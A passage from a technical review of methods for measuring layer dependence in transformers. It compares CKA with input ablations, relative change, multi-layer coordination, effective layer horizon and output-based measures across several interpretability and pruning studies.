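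Usama and Chang avoid duplicates differently, by computing one score per query. They average the scores over 100 queries and report 95% intervals from 1,000 resamples. But each matrix then has only as many rows as its query has tokens, and they do not debias the scores.

Every condition, including the controls, should use the same texts. Text with many outliers will shift the ablated and random-removal scores in the same direction, so the difference between them is usually more stable than either score. The reported interval should therefore be for that difference.

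### Why there is no universal threshold

Usama and Chang count a layer as altered when its CKA falls below 0.95. They justify the cutoff with scores from halves of the data under identical prompts, which averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. By these figures, 0.95 is about 16 standard deviations below the average, not about 300 as they state, but that is still enough to show that a score below 0.95 is not noise in their experiment. They also repeat the ranking of models with cutoffs from 0.90 to 0.99.

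The cutoff does not show when a change becomes important. Two features that matter equally to later layers can have very different variances, so losing one may lower the score a lot and losing the other hardly at all. The cutoff also does not carry over to another experiment, because the floor changes with the number of tokens and the participation ratio. The replacement value and the choice between recording the write and recording the stream matter too. Gröger and colleagues note more generally that representational similarity has no ground-truth scale.

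An ablation that leaves a sub-block's output unchanged scores 1, but lower scores have to be interpreted against controls. Suppose two MLPs both score 0.90 with the upstream contribution removed, so a cutoff at 0.95 would put them in the same class. With randomised weights, the first scores 0.99 and the second 0.60. Training has therefore made the first MLP more dependent on earlier layers than a random module would be, and the second much less dependent.

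## Experiments that combine residual-path changes with CKA

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have removed a sub-block's upstream input at inference and then used CKA to compare the sub-block's output with its output from the intact run. The closest studies each do part of this. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) removes one layer's contribution from the next layer's input, but measures the response by its length and applies CKA only to the intact model. *First Attentions Last* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2025) cuts the connections from attention modules to MLPs, after CKA scores suggested that the MLPs might work without them. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) retrains image models with no residual path around the modules of one layer. The table compares these with the study of protein language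 models from the first section.

| Study | What the experimenters change | Weights | What CKA compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The combined measurement | The upstream part of one sub-block's input | Unchanged | The same sub-block in the intact and ablated runs |
| Kim and Lim | One layer's write in a later layer's input | Unchanged | Different layers of the intact model |
| Kim and colleagues | The attention write in every MLP's input | Unchanged in one experiment, retrained in another | Successive layers of the intact model |
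| Raghu and colleagues | The residual path around one layer's modules | Retrained | Different layers of the retrained model |
| Siji and colleagues | One layer's write at some token positions | Unchanged | Different layers of the intact model |

### Removing the previous layer's write

Kim and Lim treat a whole layer as one unit. Let $g_j$ be everything that layer $j$ adds to the stream, from attention and MLP together, and let $r_i$ be the stream entering the layer before it, so that $j = i + 1$. They compute

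$$\delta_{ij} = g_j\big(r_i + g_i(r_i)\big) - g_j(r_i).$$

The first term is what layer $j$ writes in the intact run, and the second is what it writes when its input lacks layer $i$'s write. This is an input ablation with zero as the replacement value and the normalisation recomputed. Nothing lies between neighbouring layers, so the direct and total dependence of one on the other are the same. (Inside layer $j$ they still differ, because the MLP there also reads an attention write that the ablation has changed.)

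Kim and Lim divide the length of $\delta_{ij}$ by the length of layer $j$'s intact write. They measured this ratio on Wikipedia text in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. Its average over neighbouring layers rose from 0.30–0.43 at each model's earliest checkpoint to 0.52–0.80 at the end of training. So in a trained model, a typical layer's write changes by more than half its length when the layer just before it is missing.

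That seems like strong dependence, but the same ratio can occur with different CKA scores. If every write shrinks to 40% of its length, the ratio is 0.6 and CKA is 1. If the intact layer writes $[0.8u, 0.6v]$, with $u$ and $v$ as in the four-token example, and the ablation deletes the second feature, the ratio is again 0.6 but CKA is 0.87. The experiment already computes both sets of writes to calculate $\delta_{ij}$, so adding a CKA score would take no further forward passes.

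Kim and Lim tested whether the change $\delta_{ij}$ affects the model's predictions by subtracting it from the stream just after layer $j$, so that later layers receive what layer $j$ would have written without layer $i$. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). In Pythia-6.9B, subtracting $\delta_{ij}$ multiplied perplexity by 6.6, while subtracting a random vector of the same length at each token multiplied it by 3.0. The real change raised perplexity more than the random one in all seven models, and also when they extended the method to interactions among three to six layers. However, the random vectors were Gaussian, which makes them a weak control, as the previous section explained.

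CKA enters the study as a separate measurement, between layers of the intact model. Pairs of layers with more similar activations tended to have smaller ratios. The rank correlation was negative in every model, from −0.66 in Pythia-1B to −0.19 in Pythia-6.9B. (Kim and Lim describe it as covering all pairs of layers, although their set-up restricts measurements to neighbouring ones, so it is unclear how many distant pairs it includes.)

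The size of the writes alone could produce some of this correlation. If layer $i$ writes a vector that is short compared with the stream, the states before and after the write will be similar, and removing the vector will barely change the next layer's input. Kim and Lim note that their ratio does not adjust for the length of the earlier layer's write, so a short write would raise CKA and lower the ratio regardless of what information it carried.

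*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* has a closer match for the ablation alone. One of its experiments feeds the second attention module only what the first MLP writes to the residual stream, which is the same edit the pseudocode makes for attention in layer 2. But the experiment measures how often the model sorts the whole sequence correctly. That accuracy can stay the same even when the module's output changes a good deal, as long as later layers still produce the right token.

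### From similar inputs to removable connections

Kim and colleagues wanted to make training faster. When several GPUs share the work of each layer, they have to exchange results between the attention module and the MLP. Removing the connection between the two modules would make this exchange unnecessary. To see whether the connection matters, the researchers used CKA to compare successive layers of GPT-2 on four text datasets. The attention writes varied a lot from one layer to the next, but the MLP inputs, $r_l + a_l$, hardly varied. They inferred that a single attention write barely changes the MLP's input, because the stream already contains the earlier writes, and that the MLP may not always need the latest one.

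They tested this by giving each MLP $r_l$ alone, while $a_l$ still joined the stream for later layers. This is an input ablation in every layer at once. It removes the newest write and keeps the older stream, the reverse of the edit that this measurement makes. In GPT-2, cutting the connections hurt less than removing the attention modules altogether, though the loss was still large. Kim and colleagues show the GPT-2 perplexities only in plots. (They also label the model as the 117-million-parameter version while naming the checkpoint of a larger one, though they saw the same pattern at 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters.) For three larger models they give figures:

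| | LLaMA2-7B | CodeLLaMA-34B | LLaMA3.2-11B-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between successive attention writes | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| CKA between successive MLP inputs | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Perplexity, intact | 7.39 | 1.80 | 25.12 |
| Perplexity, connections cut | 892.12 | 37.06 | 504.72 |
| Perplexity, attention removed | 5,339.99 | 1,484.52 | 3,995.84 |

Despite similarities of 0.98 and above, cutting the connections multiplied perplexity by between 20 and 121. Because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, it makes the cut look mild compared with removing attention. Measured by the increase in that loss, the cut did 73% as much damage as removing attention in LLaMA2-7B, 59% as much in the vision model and 45% as much in CodeLLaMA-34B. Similarity also did not predict how much damage the cut did. LLaMA2-7B and the vision model both scored 0.98, but perplexity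 rose 121-fold in one and 20-fold in the other. This comparison is rough because the two models were tested on different data.

#### Why the inference fails

The CKA scores compare the input of one layer's MLP with the input of the next layer's MLP. These would be similar in almost any residual network. Suppose that the embedding and every write each add one feature, all with the same variance and all unrelated to one another. The MLP in layer $l$ then reads $2l$ features: the embedding, $2(l-1)$ earlier writes and the new attention write. The next MLP reads the same $2l$ features and two more, so

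$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{2l}{\sqrt{2l\,(2l+2)}} = \sqrt{\frac{l}{l+1}}.$$

This is 0.95 at layer 10 and 0.98 at layer 24, and averages 0.95 over the neighbouring pairs in a 32-layer network. No write in this example repeats any other, so the high scores come entirely from accumulation. To allow for this effect, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) averages CKA over all pairs of stream states that are $k$ layers apart, compares the result with a reference for accumulation alone, and counts only the excess as additional redundancy. The paper notes that the reference is not a null distribution, so exceeding it does not establish statistical significance.

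A more relevant comparison would be between $r_l + a_l$ and $r_l$ in the same layer, since those are the MLP's inputs with and without the connection. (*First Attentions Last* mentions similarity within a layer at one point, but its reported scores are between successive layers.) Even that comparison would not show how much the MLP depends on the connection. In the example above it gives 0.97 at layer 10, yet an MLP whose weights picked out only the attention write would lose all the input it uses if the connection were removed. Similar inputs guarantee similar outputs only if the module is not especially sensitive to the part that differs. Testing this requires running the MLP on both inputs and comparing its outputs.

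The results also depend on how many edits are made at once. In CodeLLaMA-34B, removing a single attention module other than the first gave an average perplexity of 1.81, compared with 1.80 for the intact model. Removing the first gave 4.56, and removing all of them gave 1,484.52. A model can therefore need its attention modules as a group even if removing any one of them usually does little harm. The first layer may also account for much of the damage from cutting the connections, because its MLP then receives only the embedding. Cutting one connection at a time would show how much.

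#### Deleting the most similar layers

Kim and Lim put the step from similarity to removability to a more direct test. They deleted runs of two, three or four consecutive layers and checked whether CKA predicted the resulting perplexity. In the Pythia models and OLMo-1B it did so fairly well, with rank correlations between −0.44 and −0.81, so runs of similar layers were usually cheaper to delete. In Amber-7B the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.18, which makes CKA useless as a guide there. The results for deleting two layers show the contrast:

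| Model | Perplexity, intact | Most similar pair deleted | Least similar pair deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 19.3 | 32.4 | 178.5 |
| OLMo-1B | 24.4 | 88.9 | 901.9 |
| Amber-7B | 11.0 | 55.7 | 26.9 |

In Amber-7B, deleting the pair that CKA marked as safest did about twice as much harm as deleting the pair it marked as riskiest. *Ablate and Rescue* likewise found that parallel residual streams could be highly similar without being interchangeable.

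Deleting layers can harm a model even when they depend only weakly on each other. In Pythia-1B, layers 1 and 2 had the smallest ratio of any neighbouring pair, meaning that layer 2 responded least to the loss of the layer before it. Deleting both still raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1, whereas deleting the pair with the largest ratio raised it to 90.6. As Kim and Lim point out, a layer can make a large contribution without interacting much with its neighbours. Deciding whether to delete a layer therefore requires knowing both what it contributes to the output and how much later layers depend on it.

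### Retraining without a connection

When Kim and colleagues trained models without the attention-to-MLP connections from the start, the cost almost disappeared. They trained several versions of a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on the same web text:

| Input to each MLP | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The stream with the latest attention write (standard GPT-2) | 17.75 |
| The stream without the latest attention write | 17.80 |
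| As above, but with the attention write kept in the first layer | 17.98 |
| The stream plus the first layer's attention write, normalised separately | 17.55 |
| The stream plus the latest attention write, normalised separately | 21.34 |

They did not have the compute to repeat the runs, so differences of 0.2 or so may be due to chance. A network trained without the connections ended up within about 1% of the standard one, whereas cutting them in already trained models ruined performance. During training, the other weights can learn to supply what the connections would have carried. The retrained models therefore show that an architecture can do without the connections, but not that the MLPs in an ordinary trained GPT-2 ignore them.

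The last row of the table is another reason not to use retrained performance to measure dependence. That version gave every MLP the latest attention write, yet it did far worse than two other versions that left this write out almost everywhere. Retrained performance depends on how well a design trains as well as on which information each module receives.

Raghu and colleagues also retrained models, but they removed the older part of the stream. They studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, treat each patch as a token, and add a "class" token that gathers information for classifying the image. CKA showed high similarity between early and late layers of the intact models, much higher than in convolutional networks. To test whether the residual path was responsible, they trained new models with no residual path around either module in one chosen layer. Layers before the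 chosen layer then had very little similarity to layers after it. When the chosen layer was in the middle of the network, performance fell by 4%.

The experiment is good evidence that the residual path makes distant layers similar, but the loss of similarity does not imply that later layers depend less on earlier ones. In the retrained model, every later layer still depends completely on the earlier ones, because the image can reach it only through the chosen layer. The small fall in performance suggests that the chosen layer learned to pass on most of the information needed for classification, while arranging the tokens differently. Layers can therefore have low similarity despite total dependence, and the accumulation example shows that similarity can also be high even if each layer's MLP reads only the newest write.

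Nor does the 4% predict the result of a skip ablation in a finished model, whose weights have not adapted to losing the path.

Raghu and colleagues also measured how much the residual path and the module's new write each contributed to the stream at each layer. In the first half of the network, the residual path dominated for the class token, while the modules contributed relatively more to the patch tokens. In the second half this reversed. An ablation that removes the older stream would therefore affect the two kinds of token differently depending on depth. A single score over all tokens would mostly reflect the patch tokens, because each image has only one class token, so it is better to score the two kinds separately in a vision transformer.

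### Similarity maps beside interventions

Siji and colleagues ran both an intervention and a CKA analysis on the same 26 protein language models, which process chains of amino acids much as language models process text. For the intervention, they skipped one layer at some positions in the protein and measured how much later layers changed at the other positions. In models that read from left to right, they skipped the layer at positions up to a random point and measured the effect at later positions. In models trained to fill in gaps, they hid 15% of the amino acids, skipped the layer at a random subset of positions, and measured the effect at the remaining hidden positions. They used 40 proteins and reported the largest change for each pair of layers.

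In most of the models, skipping an early or middle layer changed later layers considerably, while skipping a late layer changed little. In the intact models, these late layers also had high CKA similarity to one another. The pattern was stronger in larger models of the ESM2 family, and in the 15-billion-parameter version many layers in the second half had little effect on those after them. ESM3 was an exception, with the weakest effects mainly in its early layers, and its CKA map differed in the same way. Siji and colleagues take the agreement between the two analyses as further evidence that late layers mostly refine a prediction already in place.

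However, the two maps measure different things. The skipped positions and the measured positions never overlap, so the intervention detects only influence that attention carries from one position to another. A layer could strongly affect later MLPs at its own positions and still appear unimportant. The CKA maps do not have this restriction because they compare complete activations. This difference matters most for a second region of weak effects, in the early layers of the gap-filling models. Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers may be refining features that have little effect across positions at that stage but a large effect later.

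To explain why ESM3 is different, the same study compared the model's activations across two runs. ESM3 accepts a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure, or both, and the researchers gave it only the sequence in one run and only the structure in the other. The activations were very similar over about the first 60% of the layers, after which similarity dropped sharply. The researchers used cosine similarity instead of CKA to test whether the two activations for the same protein pointed in the same direction. The same reasoning supports reporting cosine similarity alongside CKA when comparing an intact run with an ablated one.

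Researchers can also leave the model intact and compare the vector on the residual path with the vector that a module adds to it. Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, analysed the residual connections of vision transformers trained in different ways. They concluded that models trained with labels or captions change how they process information in their middle and late layers. If CKA were used for this comparison, a high score would mean that the module's output arranges tokens much as the stream already does, and a low score would mean that it adds a new arrangement. The score would not measure how much the module depends on the stream. A module that depends entirely on the stream would score 1 if it copied its input, but could score close to 0 if it computed something new from that input.

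Walmer and colleagues also found that the training objective can change the similarity map of an otherwise identical architecture. They compared six training methods, two of which teach the model to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. In most of the models trained by reconstruction, the late layers were more similar to the early layers than to the middle layers, which produced an X-shaped pattern on the map. They suggest that the late layers rebuild the local detail present at the start. If so, two layers can look alike because the network transformed the information and then reversed the change, and the late layers rely on the middle layers despite being dissimilar to them.

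## Checking the score against other measures of layer dependence

CKA shows whether a sub-block still arranges the tokens in the same way without its upstream contribution. It does not show how far each write moved, which earlier layers were responsible, or whether the model's predictions would suffer. Other measures answer these questions:

| Question | Measure | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|---|
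| How far did the write move? | Relative change | Makes the same edit as for CKA, or skips a layer |
| Do several layers act jointly? | Coordination | Skips every combination of a few neighbouring layers |
| How far back does the dependence reach? | Effective layer horizon | Lets each sub-block read only the last $k$ writes |
| Do the predictions suffer? | Loss or KL divergence | Lets the change run on to the output |

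### Relative change in a write

If $C$ is a write at one token in the intact run and $\tilde C$ is the same write after an intervention, the relative change is

$$\frac{\|C - \tilde C\|}{\|C\|}.$$

The relative change is 0 if the write stayed the same, 1 if it vanished and 2 if it reversed direction but kept its length. The relative change has no upper limit. The ratio that Kim and Lim computed for neighbouring layers is a relative change.

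Relative change can detect changes that leave CKA at 1. When the ablation in the four-token example turned $[u, v]$ into $[u, -v]$, the relative change was 1.41 at every token. But relative change can miss changes that CKA detects, because a large constant in the write makes changes in the rest look small. Suppose a sub-block writes a constant vector of length 10 plus the feature $u$ in the intact run. In the ablated run, it writes the same constant plus $v$ in another coordinate. The relative change is 0.14, while CKA is 0. Subtracting the average intact write from both writes before taking the ratio raises the relative change to 1.41.

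The ratio gives one number per token, so the score depends on whether we take the maximum or the mean. If a sub-block's write vanishes at 10 of 10,000 tokens and stays the same at the rest, the maximum is 1 and the mean is 0.001. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum because some late layers may be needed only rarely. But CKA pools all the tokens, so the mean is fairer to compare with it.

### Skipping a layer and following the effect

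Csordás and colleagues tracked how skipping a layer $s$ changes every later write. They also measured the effect on later positions alone, by skipping the layer only up to a chosen point in the text. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half this way had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The 8B and 405B versions showed the same division, and the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3 showed a weaker form of it. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly built on one another across positions, and layers began to combine information from earlier positions only at around layer 40. Siji and colleagues adapted this partial-skipping design for protein models.

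Csordás and colleagues' printed formula for direct dependence doesn't match their description, which is to subtract only layer $s$'s write from a later layer's input. The formula subtracts the whole stream entering layer $s$, which would remove everything written before that layer and keep the layer's own write. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* gives a version that does match:

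$$c_s = r_{s+1} - r_s, \qquad \tilde r_l = r_l - c_s.$$

The two edits differ enormously in size, so anyone reproducing the result should check the published code.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* computed relative change under four interventions, on ten grade-school mathematics questions. The interventions were skipping a layer throughout, skipping it only while the model processed the question, subtracting the layer's write from a later layer's input at every position, and subtracting it only at generated tokens. Removing middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances. The study reports the same qualitative pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and three sizes of Qwen3. This agrees with Csordás and colleagues about the late layers but not about the earliest ones, which had a strong influence in their experiments. Neither study adjusts the relative change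 for the length of the removed write, so part of each pattern could reflect which layers write the most.

Another experiment by Csordás and colleagues comes closer to removing everything upstream. They replaced the entire residual stream at one token position and one layer with its average over examples and positions, then recorded how much the predicted probabilities of the answer changed. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1's predictions depended on the content of every token until about the middle of the network, and hardly depended on it after that. Because only one position loses its content, the input still varies between tokens.

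Researchers sometimes compress these results into a single number. Csordás and colleagues' depth score is the average layer index, weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_m e_m}.$$

The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or the number of steps in factual questions. The researchers take this as evidence that the models do not use more depth for harder problems. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) computes a similar score from each layer's effect on the output, and extends the skipping to blocks of up to eight consecutive layers. Such scores help compare whole models, but two models with the same score can have quite different dependencies between layers.

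### Coordination between several layers

A later layer may need two earlier layers together, which a test of one pair at a time can miss. Kim and Lim's method covers this case. For two layers, it gives $\delta_{ij}$, the part of the later layer's write that the earlier layer caused. For three layers, let $F^S$ be the stream after running only the layers in the set $S$, in their usual order. The part that needs all three is

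$$U_{123} = F^{123} - (F^{12} + F^{13} + F^{23}) + (F^1 + F^2 + F^3) - F^{\varnothing}.$$

The formula starts with the result for all three layers and subtracts the effects that smaller groups of layers account for. This subtracts single-layer effects too many times, so the formula adds the excess back.

For example, suppose the stream has three numbers, all starting at zero. Layer 1 writes 1 in the first place, layer 2 writes 1 in the second, and layer 3 writes the product of those two numbers in the third. Then $U_{123} = (0, 0, 1)$, because layer 3 writes nothing unless layers 1 and 2 have both run. If layer 3 writes the sum instead, $U_{123}$ is zero, even though layer 3 still depends on both layers. A value near zero can therefore mean that the last layer ignores the others, or that it uses each of them separately.

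Kim and Lim divide the length of $U$ by the length of the last layer's write when all the earlier layers in the group are present. They computed this for groups of two to six neighbouring layers, at the earliest available checkpoint and at the end of training:

| Model | Two layers | Four layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.06 → 0.58 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.05 → 0.66 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
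| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.79 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.06 → 0.32 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

Early in training, the value roughly halved with each layer added to the group. Training removed most of that decline and raised the value for every model and group size. In Pythia-1.4B, the rise began only after about 2 billion tokens.

The figures for large groups need some caution, because some of the growth could come from running a trained model in states that did not occur in training. With six layers, $U$ is an alternating sum of 32 versions of the last layer's write, many of them computed with several layers missing. If those versions deviated from one another in unrelated ways, the sum would be about $\sqrt{32}$, or 5.7, times as long as a typical deviation. Kim and Lim's deletion test is somewhat reassuring, though less so for large groups. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting the three-layer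 part multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for a random vector of the same length. For six layers, the factors were 1,253 for the deleted part and 898 for the random vector.

Coordination and CKA also differ in how well they predict perplexity after layers are deleted. When two consecutive layers were deleted, CKA correlated more strongly with perplexity in five of the seven models. When four were deleted, coordination correlated more strongly in six of the seven, though two of those six were nearly tied. That makes sense if longer runs of layers contain joint computation that a comparison of two layers misses. An ablation that removes everything upstream at once includes joint effects among any number of layers, but its score can't separate them. Separating them takes a lot of compute, since a group of $k$ layers needs $2^k$ partial runs of the model.

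### How far back the dependence reaches

Joseph Miller tested distance by letting each sub-block read only the last $k$ writes:

$$\tilde x_n = \sum_{j = n-k}^{n-1} w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the write of sub-block $j$ and $\tilde x_n$ is what sub-block $n$ reads. The effective layer horizon is the smallest $k$ at which the model performs about as well as it does without the limit. If that number were small, researchers tracing a circuit could ignore direct connections between distant layers.

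GPT-2 small seemed too shallow to have such a horizon. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the loss was nearly 9 under the tightest limit and fell smoothly towards the intact model's 3.14 as the limit was loosened. It fell most steeply between limits of 10 and 25 layers, so the sub-blocks were using writes from well beyond their immediate neighbours.

The test's setup partly determines the end of that curve. A limit of 25 layers doesn't affect the first 25 layers, which have no older writes to lose, and a limit of 40 affects only the last eight. The loss therefore has to approach its intact value as the limit nears 48, however much the layers depend on older writes. A fairer test would use limits of up to, say, 20 layers and apply each one only to the layers after the twentieth.

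Normalisation also affects the result here, because it enlarges the recent writes when old ones are deleted. Old writes also make up a smaller share of the stream as it grows with depth, so this growth alone may explain part of their fading influence.

An experimenter can also apply this limit to a single sub-block, such as one MLP, by restricting it to the last $k$ writes while leaving the rest of the model intact, then plotting its CKA score against $k$. This gives each sub-block its own horizon and prevents damage from accumulating across sub-blocks.

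### Effects on the model's output

These local comparisons don't show whether a change affects the model's prediction. To test this, the experimenter replaces the sub-block's intact write to the residual stream with the write it computes from the ablated input, runs the remaining layers, and compares the model's outputs in the two cases.

The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the ablated prediction $q$ with the intact prediction $p$ over every possible next token:

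$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

An ablation can change the model's predictions without changing the average loss, because better predictions at some tokens cancel out worse ones at others. KL divergence is therefore the better measure of any change in behaviour, though loss is the better measure of damage. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and an ablation lowers the correct token's probability from 0.5 to 0.25 at one position and raises it from 0.25 to 0.5 at another. The average loss stays the same, but the average KL divergence is 0.14.

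*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares deleting a layer with swapping it and its neighbour, using KL divergence and the share of top predictions that stayed the same. Without retraining, the GPT-2 and Pythia models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, but any change to the first layer was catastrophic. CKA between the layers of the intact models showed blocks of similar layers. Lad and colleagues connect these blocks with the models' robustness, although similar layers are not always dispensable.

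An output measure can also include a tolerance for small changes. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, suppress attention writes from some layer onwards and define a token's critical depth as the earliest starting layer from which the KL divergence stays below a chosen limit. Their experiments on Pythia-410M use simpler measures: the gap between the top two candidates, the entropy (spread) of the prediction, and the new rank of the original top token. These can miss a change. Entropy, for example, stays the same when two tokens swap probabilities. On the two prompts they show, suppressing the MLPs from an early layer onwards worsened the top token's rank by several orders of magnitude, while suppressing attention worsened it much less.

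Some depth measures track the prediction without changing the model. The logit lens applies the model's output weights to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) places the effective depth where the KL divergence between that early prediction and the final one drops below half its maximum, or where their top five tokens first overlap by more than 0.3. This shows the layer at which an answer becomes readable, but later layers may still depend on earlier ones in ways it does not reveal.

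CKA itself can serve near the output. *Effective Layer Pruning Through Similarity Metric Perspective* (2024) removes a candidate block of layers and scores it by

$$s = 1 - \mathrm{CKA}(R, R'),$$

where $R$ and $R'$ hold the features just before the final classifier, with and without the block. Like the combined measurement, this compares an intact run with an ablated one. But it measures the total effect of the removed block on the last features, after every layer in between has responded.

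### Similarity as a guide to damage

Deleting each layer in turn and rerunning the model is slow, so engineers often use a shortcut. They take the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, and treat the layer as dispensable if the two point in nearly the same direction. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, tested this shortcut against the fall in accuracy when a layer is deleted.

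Hinostroza and colleagues first prove that judging a layer's importance by how much it changes its input can fail completely. For any set of distinct labelled inputs, they construct a transformer with perfect accuracy in which deleting the layer that changes its input least reduces accuracy to zero. The construction requires later layers to amplify that small change, which they call a snowball effect, and other layers to make large changes in directions that do not affect the answer.

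The cosine score was also a poor guide to accuracy loss in real models, though the mismatch was less extreme. Across ten datasets and the 28 middle layers of each model, the correlation between the score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, where a reliable guide would be near −1. Layer 16 of OLMo looked unimportant by its cosine score, yet deleting it lowered accuracy by 66% on average. Hinostroza and colleagues also report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases and made substantial errors in 53.6%. The second figure is more informative, because matching the exact rank among 28 layers is hard, and a random order would miss it 96.4% of the time.

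Measuring the damage directly produced more accurate pruned models than cosine similarity did. With a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B removed and the layers chosen separately for each task, average accuracy was 67.5% when accuracy guided the choice and 59.5% when cosine similarity did, compared with 70.0% for the full model. Choosing by accuracy took 4.6 hours on average, against under nine minutes for cosine similarity. Its results also depended heavily on the data, so a measurement made on one task does not necessarily apply to another. When accuracy on general web text guided the choice, the average over the eight tasks was only 50.2%, while cosine similarity gave about 60% whatever text was used.

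#### Whether the argument carries over to CKA

The argument does carry over to CKA between a layer's input and output. A write at right angles to the stream and 5% as long gives a cosine similarity of 0.999. CKA is just as forgiving, since for small changes it too falls only with the square of the change. The construction in the proof should work for CKA as well, provided that the large irrelevant changes vary between tokens. (A constant shift would lower the cosine similarity but leave CKA at 1.)

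*AutoPruner* (2026) found such cases in models that control robots from images and instructions. In one model, layer 6 had a CKA of 0.9986 with its neighbour, which made it the first candidate for deletion, yet bypassing it changed the robot's actions considerably. *AutoPruner* compared rankings by CKA with rankings by the change in actions, and measured the success rate after eight deletions:

| Task | Ranked by change in actions | Ranked by CKA | Random order |
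|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT Long | 72% | 44% | 0% |
| FastWAM Object | 53% | 0% | 35% |

CKA was much better than chance on one task and worse than chance on the other. It had one small advantage on OpenVLA-OFT Long, where it allowed one more deletion before success fell below 90%.

Even when CKA compares an altered model with the original, instead of two neighbouring layers, it can stay high while accuracy falls. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) deleted weights from image models and found that CKA with the original often stayed above 0.8 with 40% of the weights gone, while accuracy often fell much faster, especially in vision transformers. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026), language models that had lost half their layers performed at chance on science questions, although their remaining layers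 still had high CKA with the deep layers of the full model.

The critique limits what a score from the combined measurement can predict. A high score still correctly shows that one sub-block's write kept its arrangement, but it doesn't show that the rest of the model is unaffected. For example, if an ablation turns $[10u, v]$ into $[10u, 0]$, CKA is 0.99995 and the relative change is only 0.10, but a later layer that reads only $v$ loses its entire input.

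### Later layers that correct earlier ones

Output measures have the opposite weakness, because they can make a large local change look harmless. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers often cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. They averaged the cosine similarity between the writes of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens. It was around −0.2 on average and as low as −0.4 for some pairs, whereas unrelated writes would give about zero. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

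The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. It did not appear in GPT-2 or Phi. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. Csordás and colleagues found a compatible result in Llama 3.1 70B, where most writes in the first half of the layers pointed against the existing stream and writes in the second half pointed along it.

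Negative similarity alone doesn't prove that one layer responds to the other, so Patrawala and colleagues rescaled a layer's write inside the next layer's input, from zero to twice its normal size. The opposition grew roughly in proportion to the size of the write. When they removed the write, the next layer's write often switched to pointing in the same direction as the missing one, partly replacing it, especially early in the network. They note that removing or doubling a write creates unusual inputs, so this compensation may have another cause.

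Patrawala and colleagues also examined which directions the next layer cancels, using its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the layer's write responds to small changes in its input. Along the strongest components of the previous write, many of the responses were close to −1, the value at which the next layer removes the component entirely. Another group was near +0.5, which means the layer strengthened those components. They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this explanation.

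If layer 5 writes a vector $a$ and layer 6 responds by including $-0.8a$ in its own write, $0.2a$ remains in the stream. If $a$ is deleted before layer 6 runs, layer 6 no longer writes $-0.8a$. A local comparison at layer 6 measures this $0.8a$ change in its write, but the change in loss depends on the $0.2a$ now missing from the stream. If layer 6 had responded with exactly $-a$, the deletion would leave the stream after layer 6 unchanged, and the loss would not change either.

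Corrections made by later layers cannot affect an input-ablation score, because the score involves nothing downstream of the sub-block. However, a layer that corrects an earlier one will look strongly dependent on it. That dependence is real, but it may consist largely of removing what the earlier layer wrote, so it is not evidence that the correcting layer builds on the earlier one.

To see how much later layers compensate for a change in the sub-block's write, the experimenter can compare the change's total effect on the loss with its direct effect, measured with the later layers' writes frozen at their intact values. If the direct effect is much larger, the later layers were compensating. Local and output measures may also differ because later layers do not use the part of the write that changed.

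### When the measures disagree

The scores below are invented examples for one MLP after an input ablation. They include the mean relative change over all tokens and the increase in loss when the ablated write replaces the intact one. A loss increase of 1.5 multiplies perplexity by about 4.5. The figures are not thresholds, and each row is for an experimenter who has run the controls for outliers, sample size and unusual inputs.

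| CKA | Relative change | Increase in loss | What to conclude | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.00 | The MLP hardly uses the removed contribution on this text | Other kinds of text |
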